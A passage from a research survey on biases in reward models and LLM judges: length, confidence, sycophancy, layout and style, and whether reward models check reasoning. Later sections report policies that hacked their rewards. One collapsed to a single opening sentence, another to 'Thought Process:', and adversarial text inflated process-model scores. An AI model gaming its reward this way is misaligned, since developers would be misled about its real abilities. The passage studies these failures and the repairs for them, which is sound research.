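*CoLD* (2025) addresses length bias in single steps by training the process reward model together with a second network that estimates this bias. The reward model's loss increases with the squared correlation between its scores and step length, while the second network learns to produce estimates that correlate with length as strongly as possible. These estimates then correct the scores of new steps by an adjustable amount. The penalty treats the whole correlation as spurious, but a long step may contain a justification that a short one leaves out, so the method could also remove some legitimate information.

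Existing process models also label too many steps as correct, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). The paper reports that 73.1% of the steps in the PRM800K data are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A model that called every step correct would be right about that 73.1% and miss every error. If a user adds up the step scores, this leniency increases the advantage of solutions with more steps.

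### Expressed confidence

A direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged one, so some preference for confidence is reasonable. The preference becomes harmful when it extends to wrong answers. Fein and colleagues tested this by comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." on four collections of reasoning and knowledge questions.

All five classifiers preferred the direct version of a wrong answer to the hedged version. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, so they often preferred the confident wrong answer.

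The correction reduced this bias in all five classifiers. Afterwards, each classifier preferred the direct version when it had ranked the answers to a question correctly, and the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Where the original and corrected classifiers disagreed on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the answers preferred by the corrected classifiers as more uncertain in tone, so the probe also had an effect outside the questions used to build it.

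In a second test, Fein and colleagues added the words "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label got the highest reward. The table gives the correlation they found between the preferred label and whether the classifier had chosen the right answer to that question. Higher is better.

| Classifier | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
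| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

The full correction doubles the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cuts it by more than half for the two Llama-based classifiers. The preference for a confident label in those two evidently carried some information about whether the classifier was right, and the full correction removed that information along with the bias. A developer would have to choose the correction's strength separately for each classifier.

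In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the strongest LLM judges and the newest Skywork classifiers lost 5.9% to 11.6% of their correct verdicts because of a confident tone. The training data seem to matter, since two generations of Skywork classifiers share the base model Llama 3.1 8B, yet the older one lost 21.6% and the newer one 6.3%. Correcting another bias can also increase confidence. In Lamparth, Fein and colleagues' *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a length penalty during training shortened answers but also made the policy overconfident.

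### Agreement with the user

To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a classifier gave the correct option the highest reward. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt, either the right answer or a wrong one. The table shows how often the classifier favoured the suggested answer.

| Classifier | Wrong suggestion (ideal: 0%) | Right suggestion (ideal: 100%) |
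|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Even the best classifier went from a correct ranking to an incorrect one in nearly a quarter of cases. The two classifiers based on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27.5 points, so training data or method must have a large effect. DeBERTa's figures reflect instability as well as a preference for agreement, since it had ranked all of its selected questions correctly before but ranked only 60.2% of them correctly once the user suggested the right answer.

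The correction that worked for length failed for agreement, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that the classifiers represent agreement along the same direction as useful information, so removing agreement also removes that information.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four classifiers and three LLM judges with people. The classifiers were all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and the judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of 100 questions that expressed an opinion, a language model rewrote an answer to agree excessively with the user, then rewrote that version to be neutral, so that both versions had been through a rewriting step and differed mainly in agreement. Three people judged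 each pair.

People preferred the agreeable version in about 50% of the pairs, while the judges preferred it in about 75% to 85%. The classifiers' rate was close to the human one, but before retraining they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of these pairs. Choosing at random would give 50% disagreement. The classifiers therefore often chose differently from people, but they didn't systematically favour flattery more than people did.

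Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same version of Claude, which lost only 8.1% of its correct verdicts when they added flattery. This is probably because they add flattery to the worse of two answers, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues compare two versions of the same answer. Flattery may sway a verdict when the answers are similar in quality but not when one is clearly better.

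Instructions against flattery do not always help. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rank answers according to Anthropic's published constitution. This document sets out principles for Anthropic's Claude models and explicitly discourages sycophancy, or excessive agreement. The same models also scored the answers on rubric criteria, 89 in total across the experiments. To score sycophancy, a model compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance differed.

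Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a weight for each criterion so that the weighted sum of scores predicted the rankings. The weight for sycophancy should have been negative. It was for GPT-OSS 20B, but it was near zero for Qwen3 14B and positive for Gemma 3 12B. So Gemma's preferences favoured sycophancy despite the constitution, at least after accounting for the other criteria. Scoring errors, or overlap between sycophancy and another criterion, could also affect these weights.

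This reward is a visible sum, so a developer can change the weight directly. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty and trained the language models on the answers with the highest reward, the trained models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it. This held for all three models and for types of text not included in the training.

### Layout, jargon and vague claims

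Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other features. The models preferred an answer rewritten as a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so the classifiers disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vague claims, the classifiers disagreed with people on over half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The LLM judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

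The classifiers' training data partly explain these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, for example as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at −0.12 with human preferences but at +0.36 with the classifiers' preferences. Training apparently turned a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference in the reward models.

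Retraining the classifiers with additional pairs, in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost, reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but only 3.4 points for length. For sycophancy it rose to 44.4%, because the classifiers had already preferred agreeable answers slightly less often than people did, and retraining lowered that rate further.

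Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to remove format biases without retraining. They looked for neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the classifier scores a new answer, their method sets each of these neurons to its median activity, so that differences in format no longer pass through them. They edited less than 2% of all neurons.

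The test splits RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer has more or less of a feature than the worse one. The table shows results for FsfairX, a classifier. The table omits bold text because one of the two groups was too small to be informative.

| Feature | Better answer has more | Better answer has less | Less, neurons edited | Less, length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 85.1% |
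| Paragraph breaks | 93.2% | 75.6% | 74.9% | 86.6% |
| Overlap with prompt | 79.5% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 77.3% |

FsfairX is 17.2 points less accurate when the better answer is shorter than when it is longer, probably because it has a length bias. The two groups contain different pairs, but a larger classifier scored 96.7% when the better answer was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter, so the second group is not inherently much harder. Editing the neurons hardly changes FsfairX's accuracy gap and makes the result for paragraph breaks slightly worse.

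A penalty of 0.001 per character did better than editing the neurons on all four features. It raised accuracy on the whole test from 86.7% to 89.7%, compared with 86.8% for the edited neurons. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, the penalty raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 59.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% when the right answer did. Editing the neurons changed both figures by less than one percentage point.

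### The style of particular language models

A reward model may also favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Malik and colleagues had found a slight preference for answers from a reward model's own base model. Fein and colleagues measured resemblance on a continuous scale. They computed the log probability that a language model m assigns to an answer, divided it by the answer's length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models:

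$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}(s_p),\qquad s_m=\frac{\ln P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

For example, if a Qwen model gives an answer −0.5 per byte and the median of the others is −0.7, the difference is +0.2, so the answer is more typical of Qwen than of the other models. The subtraction matters because predictable text has a high probability under every model.

Across 4,800 answers, the absolute correlation between this measure and the reward averaged 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the classifier. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the classifier ranked the answers. The newer classifiers were about as sensitive as DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues list both this bias and the bias towards agreement among those that a linear correction does not solve.

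The measurement does not control for answer quality. The ten language models include old and new ones, and if the newer ones write better answers, text that resembles theirs may deserve more reward. The correlations are therefore better read as an upper limit on pure style bias than as a measure of it.

For the implicit reward, the evidence on style is indirect. Curci and colleagues studied a cheap way to make DPO training data, in which the answer of a larger model always counts as chosen and that of a smaller model as rejected. Suppose the larger model uses some feature with probability p_c and the smaller one with probability p_r. If the two write independently, anyone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with an accuracy of

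$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by preferring bold text. More data from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut.

The data did contain these shortcuts. With Qwen3-4B as the larger model and Qwen3-0.6B as the smaller one, the chosen answer was longer in 81.7% of pairs, compared with 55.3% in the original dataset, which used many models and an LLM judge. Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that used only style features such as bold text and hash marks, not length. On two such datasets of maths answers, it scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% and 100% of the time.

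During DPO training on these data, the implicit reward ranked pairs correctly about 27% more often than with the original dataset, but the policies improved less. OLMo2-1B-SFT, for example, gained 4.8 points on a set of benchmarks with the original data but lost 0.14 on average with data from two models. The implicit reward had apparently learned to recognise which model wrote an answer.

Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences or test the implicit reward on pairs that differ only in style, so the cause remains an inference. When nine models wrote the answers, still without a judge, the average result improved for three of four policies, as expected if the explanation is right. Nothing in their formula is specific to DPO, so a classifier trained on the same pairs could use the same shortcut.

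### Coverage of the four kinds

| Feature | Classifier | Generative | Implicit | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Bias in either direction | Bias in either direction, depending on the judge | Follows from the summed formula | Correlation of score with step length |
| Confidence | Shown | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agreement with user | Shown | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Layout | Shown | Shown | Indirect evidence | Unknown |
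| Style of a particular model | Weak correlation | Unknown | Indirect evidence | Unknown |

Length is the only feature that affects the scores of all four kinds, but not all four have been shown to prefer longer answers in general. None of these studies tested whether implicit or process reward models favour confident or agreeable answers. Fein and colleagues' hedged and direct answers could be used unchanged to test a DPO-trained model, since the test needs only a score for each answer. A test of process models would have to put the hedge or compliment into a single step and leave the reasoning unchanged.

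## Do reward models check reasoning, or only its appearance?

A reward model can be unaffected by length, flattery and layout and still fail to check whether a solution is right. Correct maths solutions tend to proceed in orderly steps, linked by words such as "therefore", and end in a clear result. A reward model that had learned only this appearance would still rank many pairs of solutions correctly. To test whether a model has learned more, researchers make changes whose effect on correctness they know. If they change the numbers in a question but not the solution, a correct solution becomes wrong and its reward should fall. The reward should stay the same if they only rephrase the solution.

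### Solutions without their questions

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on four reward models: two Skywork process models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an outcome model and a process model from the RLHFlow project, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. All four estimate whether a solution is correct. The comparison included no classifier trained on preference pairs, no prompted judge and no implicit reward model.

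Xu and colleagues found that removing the question changed the smaller Skywork model's rewards less than any other edit they tested. Attaching the solution to a different question changed the rewards more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them more still, especially on GSM8K. Rewards also changed a lot when they removed all the steps and kept only the final answer.

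They then let each reward model pick the best of several solutions after the same kinds of change. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four maths benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the Skywork models, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote them for the RLHFlow models.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow outcome, best of 8 | RLHFlow process, best of 8 |
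|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong question and full solution | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The table supports a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues make. They conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters little. But the RLHFlow outcome model adds 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so the question accounts for more than a quarter of the benefit. The Skywork models add only 2 or 3 points even with the question, so their losses of 0.4 and 0.2 points without it are hard to interpret.

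A reward model can also legitimately find many mistakes without the question, because a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. In the cable example, anyone could spot the mistake in "60 − 26 = 44" without knowing what the numbers mean. Answer B correctly calculates that 20% off 10 dollars leaves 8, and is wrong only because of the word "each" in the question. Selection without the question may work well because most mistakes in these benchmarks are like the one in "60 − 26 = 44", or because the reward models miss most mistakes like answer B's even when they have the question.

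A perfect checker should lose its benefit when given the wrong question, because every candidate solution would then be wrong and get a low reward. Xu and colleagues see the RLHFlow models' drop to the level of no selection as further evidence that they rely on consistency, but a perfect checker would show the same drop. The smaller Skywork model, by contrast, keeps about half of its small benefit. A checker should also react strongly to altered numbers, as these models do. The models seem to use the question when they have it, but they can still give high rewards when it is missing.

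### Which errors lower a process model's reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on two process models with 7 billion parameters, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways and checked that each alteration had the intended effect. The table shows the mean change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

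| Change | Should the reward fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question altered | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Unclear | −0.07 | −0.20 |

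Stylistic rephrasing changed the reward by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. Both models are therefore less sensitive to rephrasing than the classifiers and judges that Wu and colleagues tested, although a small change in reward can still reverse the ranking of two similar solutions.

The table's figures for swapped questions do not fit the discussion in the same paper. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes a swapped question, with changes concentrated around −0.8, while Qwen mostly keeps its high rewards. In the table, however, Qwen's reward falls further than Skywork's, and Skywork's mean change of −0.20 is hard to reconcile with a concentration around −0.8. It is unclear which account is correct, so this row can't establish which model is more sensitive to the question.

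The two models' scores mean different things, which helps explain the other rows. Qwen's model is meant to find the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues use its lowest step score as the reward. Skywork's model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and they use its score at the last step. In their example of a false assumption, a solution assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20 and then continues as before. An unused assumption is an error in the reasoning but hardly changes the chance of a correct result, so Skywork's small drop of 0.15 may partly follow from what it was trained to predict. That explanation doesn't work for altered numbers, because the old result no longer answers the question, yet Skywork's reward falls by only 0.45 on average. Part of the difference between the models could come from their starting rewards, since a reward of 0.5 can fall by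 at most 0.5.

Qwen's mean of −0.78 also averages over two outcomes. Its reward fell by the full 1 for many solutions with a false assumption, but barely changed for a substantial number of others.

Labels based on the chance of success can lead a process model to approve false statements. These labels come from a policy's attempts to finish the solution, and the policy may recover from a false step or fail after a true one, so a false step can be labelled good and a true one bad. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on such labels that gave a high score to the step "481 is prime", although 481 is 13 × 37, and a low score to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 into 23. Approving false steps can be particularly harmful in guided search, because the policy may keep extending a flawed partial solution, as *The Hidden Bias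 of Process Reward Models* points out.

### Extra steps and a different order

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five process reward models and a Llama 3 8B model prompted as a critic on 4,687 maths solutions. A language model had inserted an error into many of these solutions. The study then altered the solutions in ways that should not affect correctness, by adding steps that restated earlier ones, reordering steps where the logic allowed it, or inserting words such as "clearly". The table shows how strongly each model's scores correlated with correctness, and how much of that correlation each change removed.

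| Model | Original correlation | Lost with restated steps | Lost with reordering | Lost with confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM 7B | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM 8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
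| Llama 3 8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Restating steps hurts Qwen and DeepSeek most, while reordering them hurts Math-Shepherd and Skywork most. Some of the effect of reordering may be justified, because annotators who checked a sample of 500 altered solutions found invalid reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they found but did not check every solution by hand. RLHFlow's results are not very informative because its scores hardly tracked correctness even before the solutions were altered. The critic was the most stable of the models whose scores did track correctness, but its base model and training differ from those of the process models, so its stability can't be attributed to its generative design.

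Confident words had little effect on any of the process models. This suggests the preference for a confident tone seen in classifiers and LLM judges is weaker in process models, at least when the tone comes from single words in a maths solution.

Qwen's weakness for restated steps may seem to contradict Tiwari and colleagues, who found that extra words left its reward almost unchanged. But extra words inside a step don't add steps, and the two papers also differ in how they combine scores. Shihab and colleagues analyse the average. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m restated steps with an average score of r̄_new, the solution's score changes by

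$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r)$$

Adding two restated steps that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average step score by 0.1, to 0.7. Restating something correct usually scores well, so padding can reduce an error's effect on the average. Under this change, 47.6% of Qwen's scores rose by more than a tenth of their original value. If the overall score is the minimum step score instead, extra steps can't raise it unless they also raise the scores of existing steps.

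### Training a policy on the appearance of reasoning

Tiwari and colleagues also tried to raise the reward of flawed solutions by adding text optimized with gradients. This raised the reward greatly for a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly for the 7-billion version, and Qwen's model was resistant to it.

In a more realistic test, they trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics contest for American high-school students, with the process model's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

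To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. Correct reasoning can't explain the remaining 57%, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The policy may have learned to write elaborate steps that look like progress however they are worded. The exact split also depends on how much rephrasing lowers the reward of ordinary solutions, which a test on the untrained policy's solutions would have shown.

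The drop of 0.169 is much larger than the average change of 0.02 from rephrasing in the earlier test. The two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that the earlier test rephrased ordinary solutions, while the policy's training had favored wording that earned a high reward. Even if a reward model rarely reacts to wording, training can lead the policy to the cases where it does. A small average effect on ordinary text therefore doesn't show that a reward model is safe to train against.

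With Qwen's process reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The minimum rule makes this answer attractive. Adding steps to a solution can leave its lowest step score unchanged or lower it, but never raise it:

$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_n,r_{n+1})\le\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

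In the cable example, the correct answer A had a reward of 0.75 under this rule. An opening sentence that makes no mathematical claim might score 0.99, higher than the correct solution. The same sentence should score poorly with Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, because announcing a solution to an AIME problem hardly helps to solve it. To raise Skywork's reward, the policy had to write something that resembled progress.

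### The same opening line from a generative judge

A policy trained against a generative reward model had already collapsed in a similar way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. It received a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and returned yes if the two answers matched and no if they didn't. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions, and during training its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

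On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3%. The latter is the sentence from the Qwen run without its first word. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and two collections on general subjects. None of the empty answers can match a reference answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The last column of the table shows each judge's highest false positive rate for a single empty answer on a single set of questions.

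| Judge | Kind | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | LLM judge | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | LLM judge | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | LLM judge | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained verifier | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LLM judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | LLM judge | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | Trained verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
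| o1 | LLM judge | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Trained verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The prompt for the LLM judges already covered these cases by telling them to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. These failures are also hard to predict from the judges' results on ordinary answers. Qwen2.5 72B's verdicts on real solutions agreed closely with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

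A judge's results on one benchmark also don't predict its results on another. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% of the empty answers on GSM8K and 3.6% on AIME, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME.

### Why a larger or more thoughtful judge can do worse

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the false positive rate rose and fell as size increased. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, rarely accepted empty answers, but it was nearly useless as a judge because its verdicts on real solutions barely agreed with people's. The rate was higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models best combined a low false positive rate with accurate verdicts on real solutions.

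Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their own answer, rather than the policy's, with the reference. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, but rarely saw it in other models. If they are right, a capable judge would accept an empty answer because its own answer matched the reference.

Their experiments with reasoning offer some support. They asked four judges to reason before giving a verdict and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Each cell in the table shows the average false positive rate for an immediate verdict, then the rate with reasoning and voting.

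| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

With reasoning, all four judges accept empty answers most often on the easy GSM8K problems and least often on AIME. This is what we would expect if they solve the problems themselves, because their own result matches the reference only on problems they can solve. That doesn't fully explain the errors, since the Llama judges' immediate verdicts are almost equally bad on easy and hard problems. Reasoning also doesn't protect a judge against a policy trained against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B found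 patterns that misled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt is a more direct test, because a judge can't solve a problem it isn't given. For Qwen2.5 72B, this lowered the average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the question can't be the sole cause there. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for maths, but not for general subjects, where a judge often needs it to determine whether two answers are equivalent.

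Removing the question reveals two different faults. The process models that Xu and colleagues tested could give a solution a high reward even when they were given no question. In Zhao and colleagues' judges, the question apparently drew attention away from the answer they were supposed to grade.

### The Master-RM repair

Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness with additional training data. They started with 160,000 graded answers that had been used to train Multi-sub RM, a verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled that sentence as wrong. The first sentence typically describes what has to be found but doesn't solve the problem. None of these sentences matched any of the ten empty answers in the test.

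The resulting models are called Master-RM. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% at most, while the 32-billion version accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% at most. Accuracy on real solutions did not suffer. On VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer, the smaller Master-RM scored 94.5% and Multi-sub RM scored 95.0%. On the harder version of the benchmark, Master-RM scored higher, at 84.4% compared with 82.5%.

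Most of the improvement came before the extra sentences were added. Multi-sub RM and the smaller Master-RM both start from Qwen2.5 7B, which accepted 12.6% of the empty answers when prompted as a judge. Training on the 160,000 ordinary examples and using a different prompt lowered the rate to 1.1%, and adding the sentences lowered it to 0.1%. The sentences helped most in the worst cases, such as NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM accepted 11.5% of blank answers. In this case, a weakness of a generative reward model nearly disappeared without a change of design.

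These tests used a fixed list of answers, so they can't show whether a policy trained against Master-RM would learn to exploit another weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing phrases that usually come later in a solution, such as those introducing a check of the result.

### One symptom with two causes

The two policies ended up with almost the same opening sentence, but the reward models accepted it for different reasons. Qwen's process model is trained to find errors, and an opening sentence contains none, so its high score is correct by that standard. The mistake is treating the absence of errors as proof of a solution. A generative judge with a reference answer has to check whether the response's result matches the reference, so its "yes" is wrong because an opening sentence contains no result.

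So the two models need different remedies. Training the process model to detect errors more accurately would not help, because there is no error to detect. A developer would have to require a final answer or also reward progress. The judge needs to learn that an answer without a result can't match the reference, which Master-RM's extra examples teach. The shared symptom is therefore weak evidence for a shared weakness, although neither reward required the policy to solve the problem.

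The similar wording probably comes from the policies. Both were Qwen2.5 models, and such sentences are a common way to begin a solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide evidence that the policy's habits matter as much as the judge's mistakes. For each of 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main training runs in which the policy came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. In only six of those runs did it first exploit the kind that the judge accepted most often.

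False positive rates such as those measured by Zhao and colleagues identify a judge's weak points, but they do not by themselves predict which one a policy will exploit, which also depends on how often the policy writes each answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy writes one empty answer in 2% of its attempts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while it writes another in 0.5% of attempts and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the policy earns about 12 rewards for the first answer and 4 or 5 for the second, so training reinforces the first one sooner.

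### Classifiers and implicit rewards

Xu, Tiwari, Shihab, Zhao and their colleagues all worked with models that judge correctness, so their results don't settle how implicit reward models or classifiers trained on preference pairs would respond to a missing question or an empty solution.

Earlier results show that classifiers and implicit reward models can both depend on a solution's appearance. Wu and colleagues found that a classifier can depend on its layout, and Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward can depend on its wording. Neither group's experiments tested whether the reward model used the question.

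Preference training does little to make a reward model use the question when the answers alone reveal which one is better. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss never compares an answer to the right question with the same answer to a different one. Srivastava and colleagues address this gap with training pairs that use an unrelated question. The tests by Xu and colleagues would be easy to run on an implicit reward by computing both log probabilities with the question removed or swapped.

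### Hard problems and newer judges

The training results from Tiwari and colleagues come from two families of process reward model and one small policy, which could hardly solve the problems used. A policy that almost never finds a correct solution has little chance to learn that correct solutions earn a high reward, so it may be able to raise its reward only by improving the appearance of its answers. A stronger policy on easier problems might have improved its accuracy as well.

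Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that a policy is much more likely to learn to exploit a generative judge when the problems are hard for it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against generative judges on a hard and an easy set of problems. It learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on the hard set, where it solved 16.6% of problems before training, and in none of 12 runs on the easy set, where it solved 76.1%.

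They attribute this to the training method, GRPO, which Tiwari and colleagues also used. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and the update favours those with a higher reward than the rest of the group. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only one of eight to earn a reward, so the update favours it strongly. On an easy problem, most real solutions earn the same reward, so the empty answer has little advantage.

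However, Lyu and colleagues had to encourage the exploitation. Before training, fewer than 20 of the policy's 174,760 answers were of the empty or misleading kinds, so they added such answers to its fine-tuning data. In three control runs without them, the policy never exploited the judge. Training with Qwen's process model led to collapse without this preparation, possibly because the model's scores are graded. A policy can gradually raise its lowest step score by making fewer claims, while a yes-or-no judge gives no reward for an almost empty answer.

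Using AIME problems therefore probably made Tiwari and colleagues' results more extreme. But collapse can happen without them, since Zhao and colleagues' policy also collapsed, and it was larger and trained on general questions from the web. Hard problems are also an important use of reward models, because developers want policies to learn to solve problems that the policies can't yet solve.

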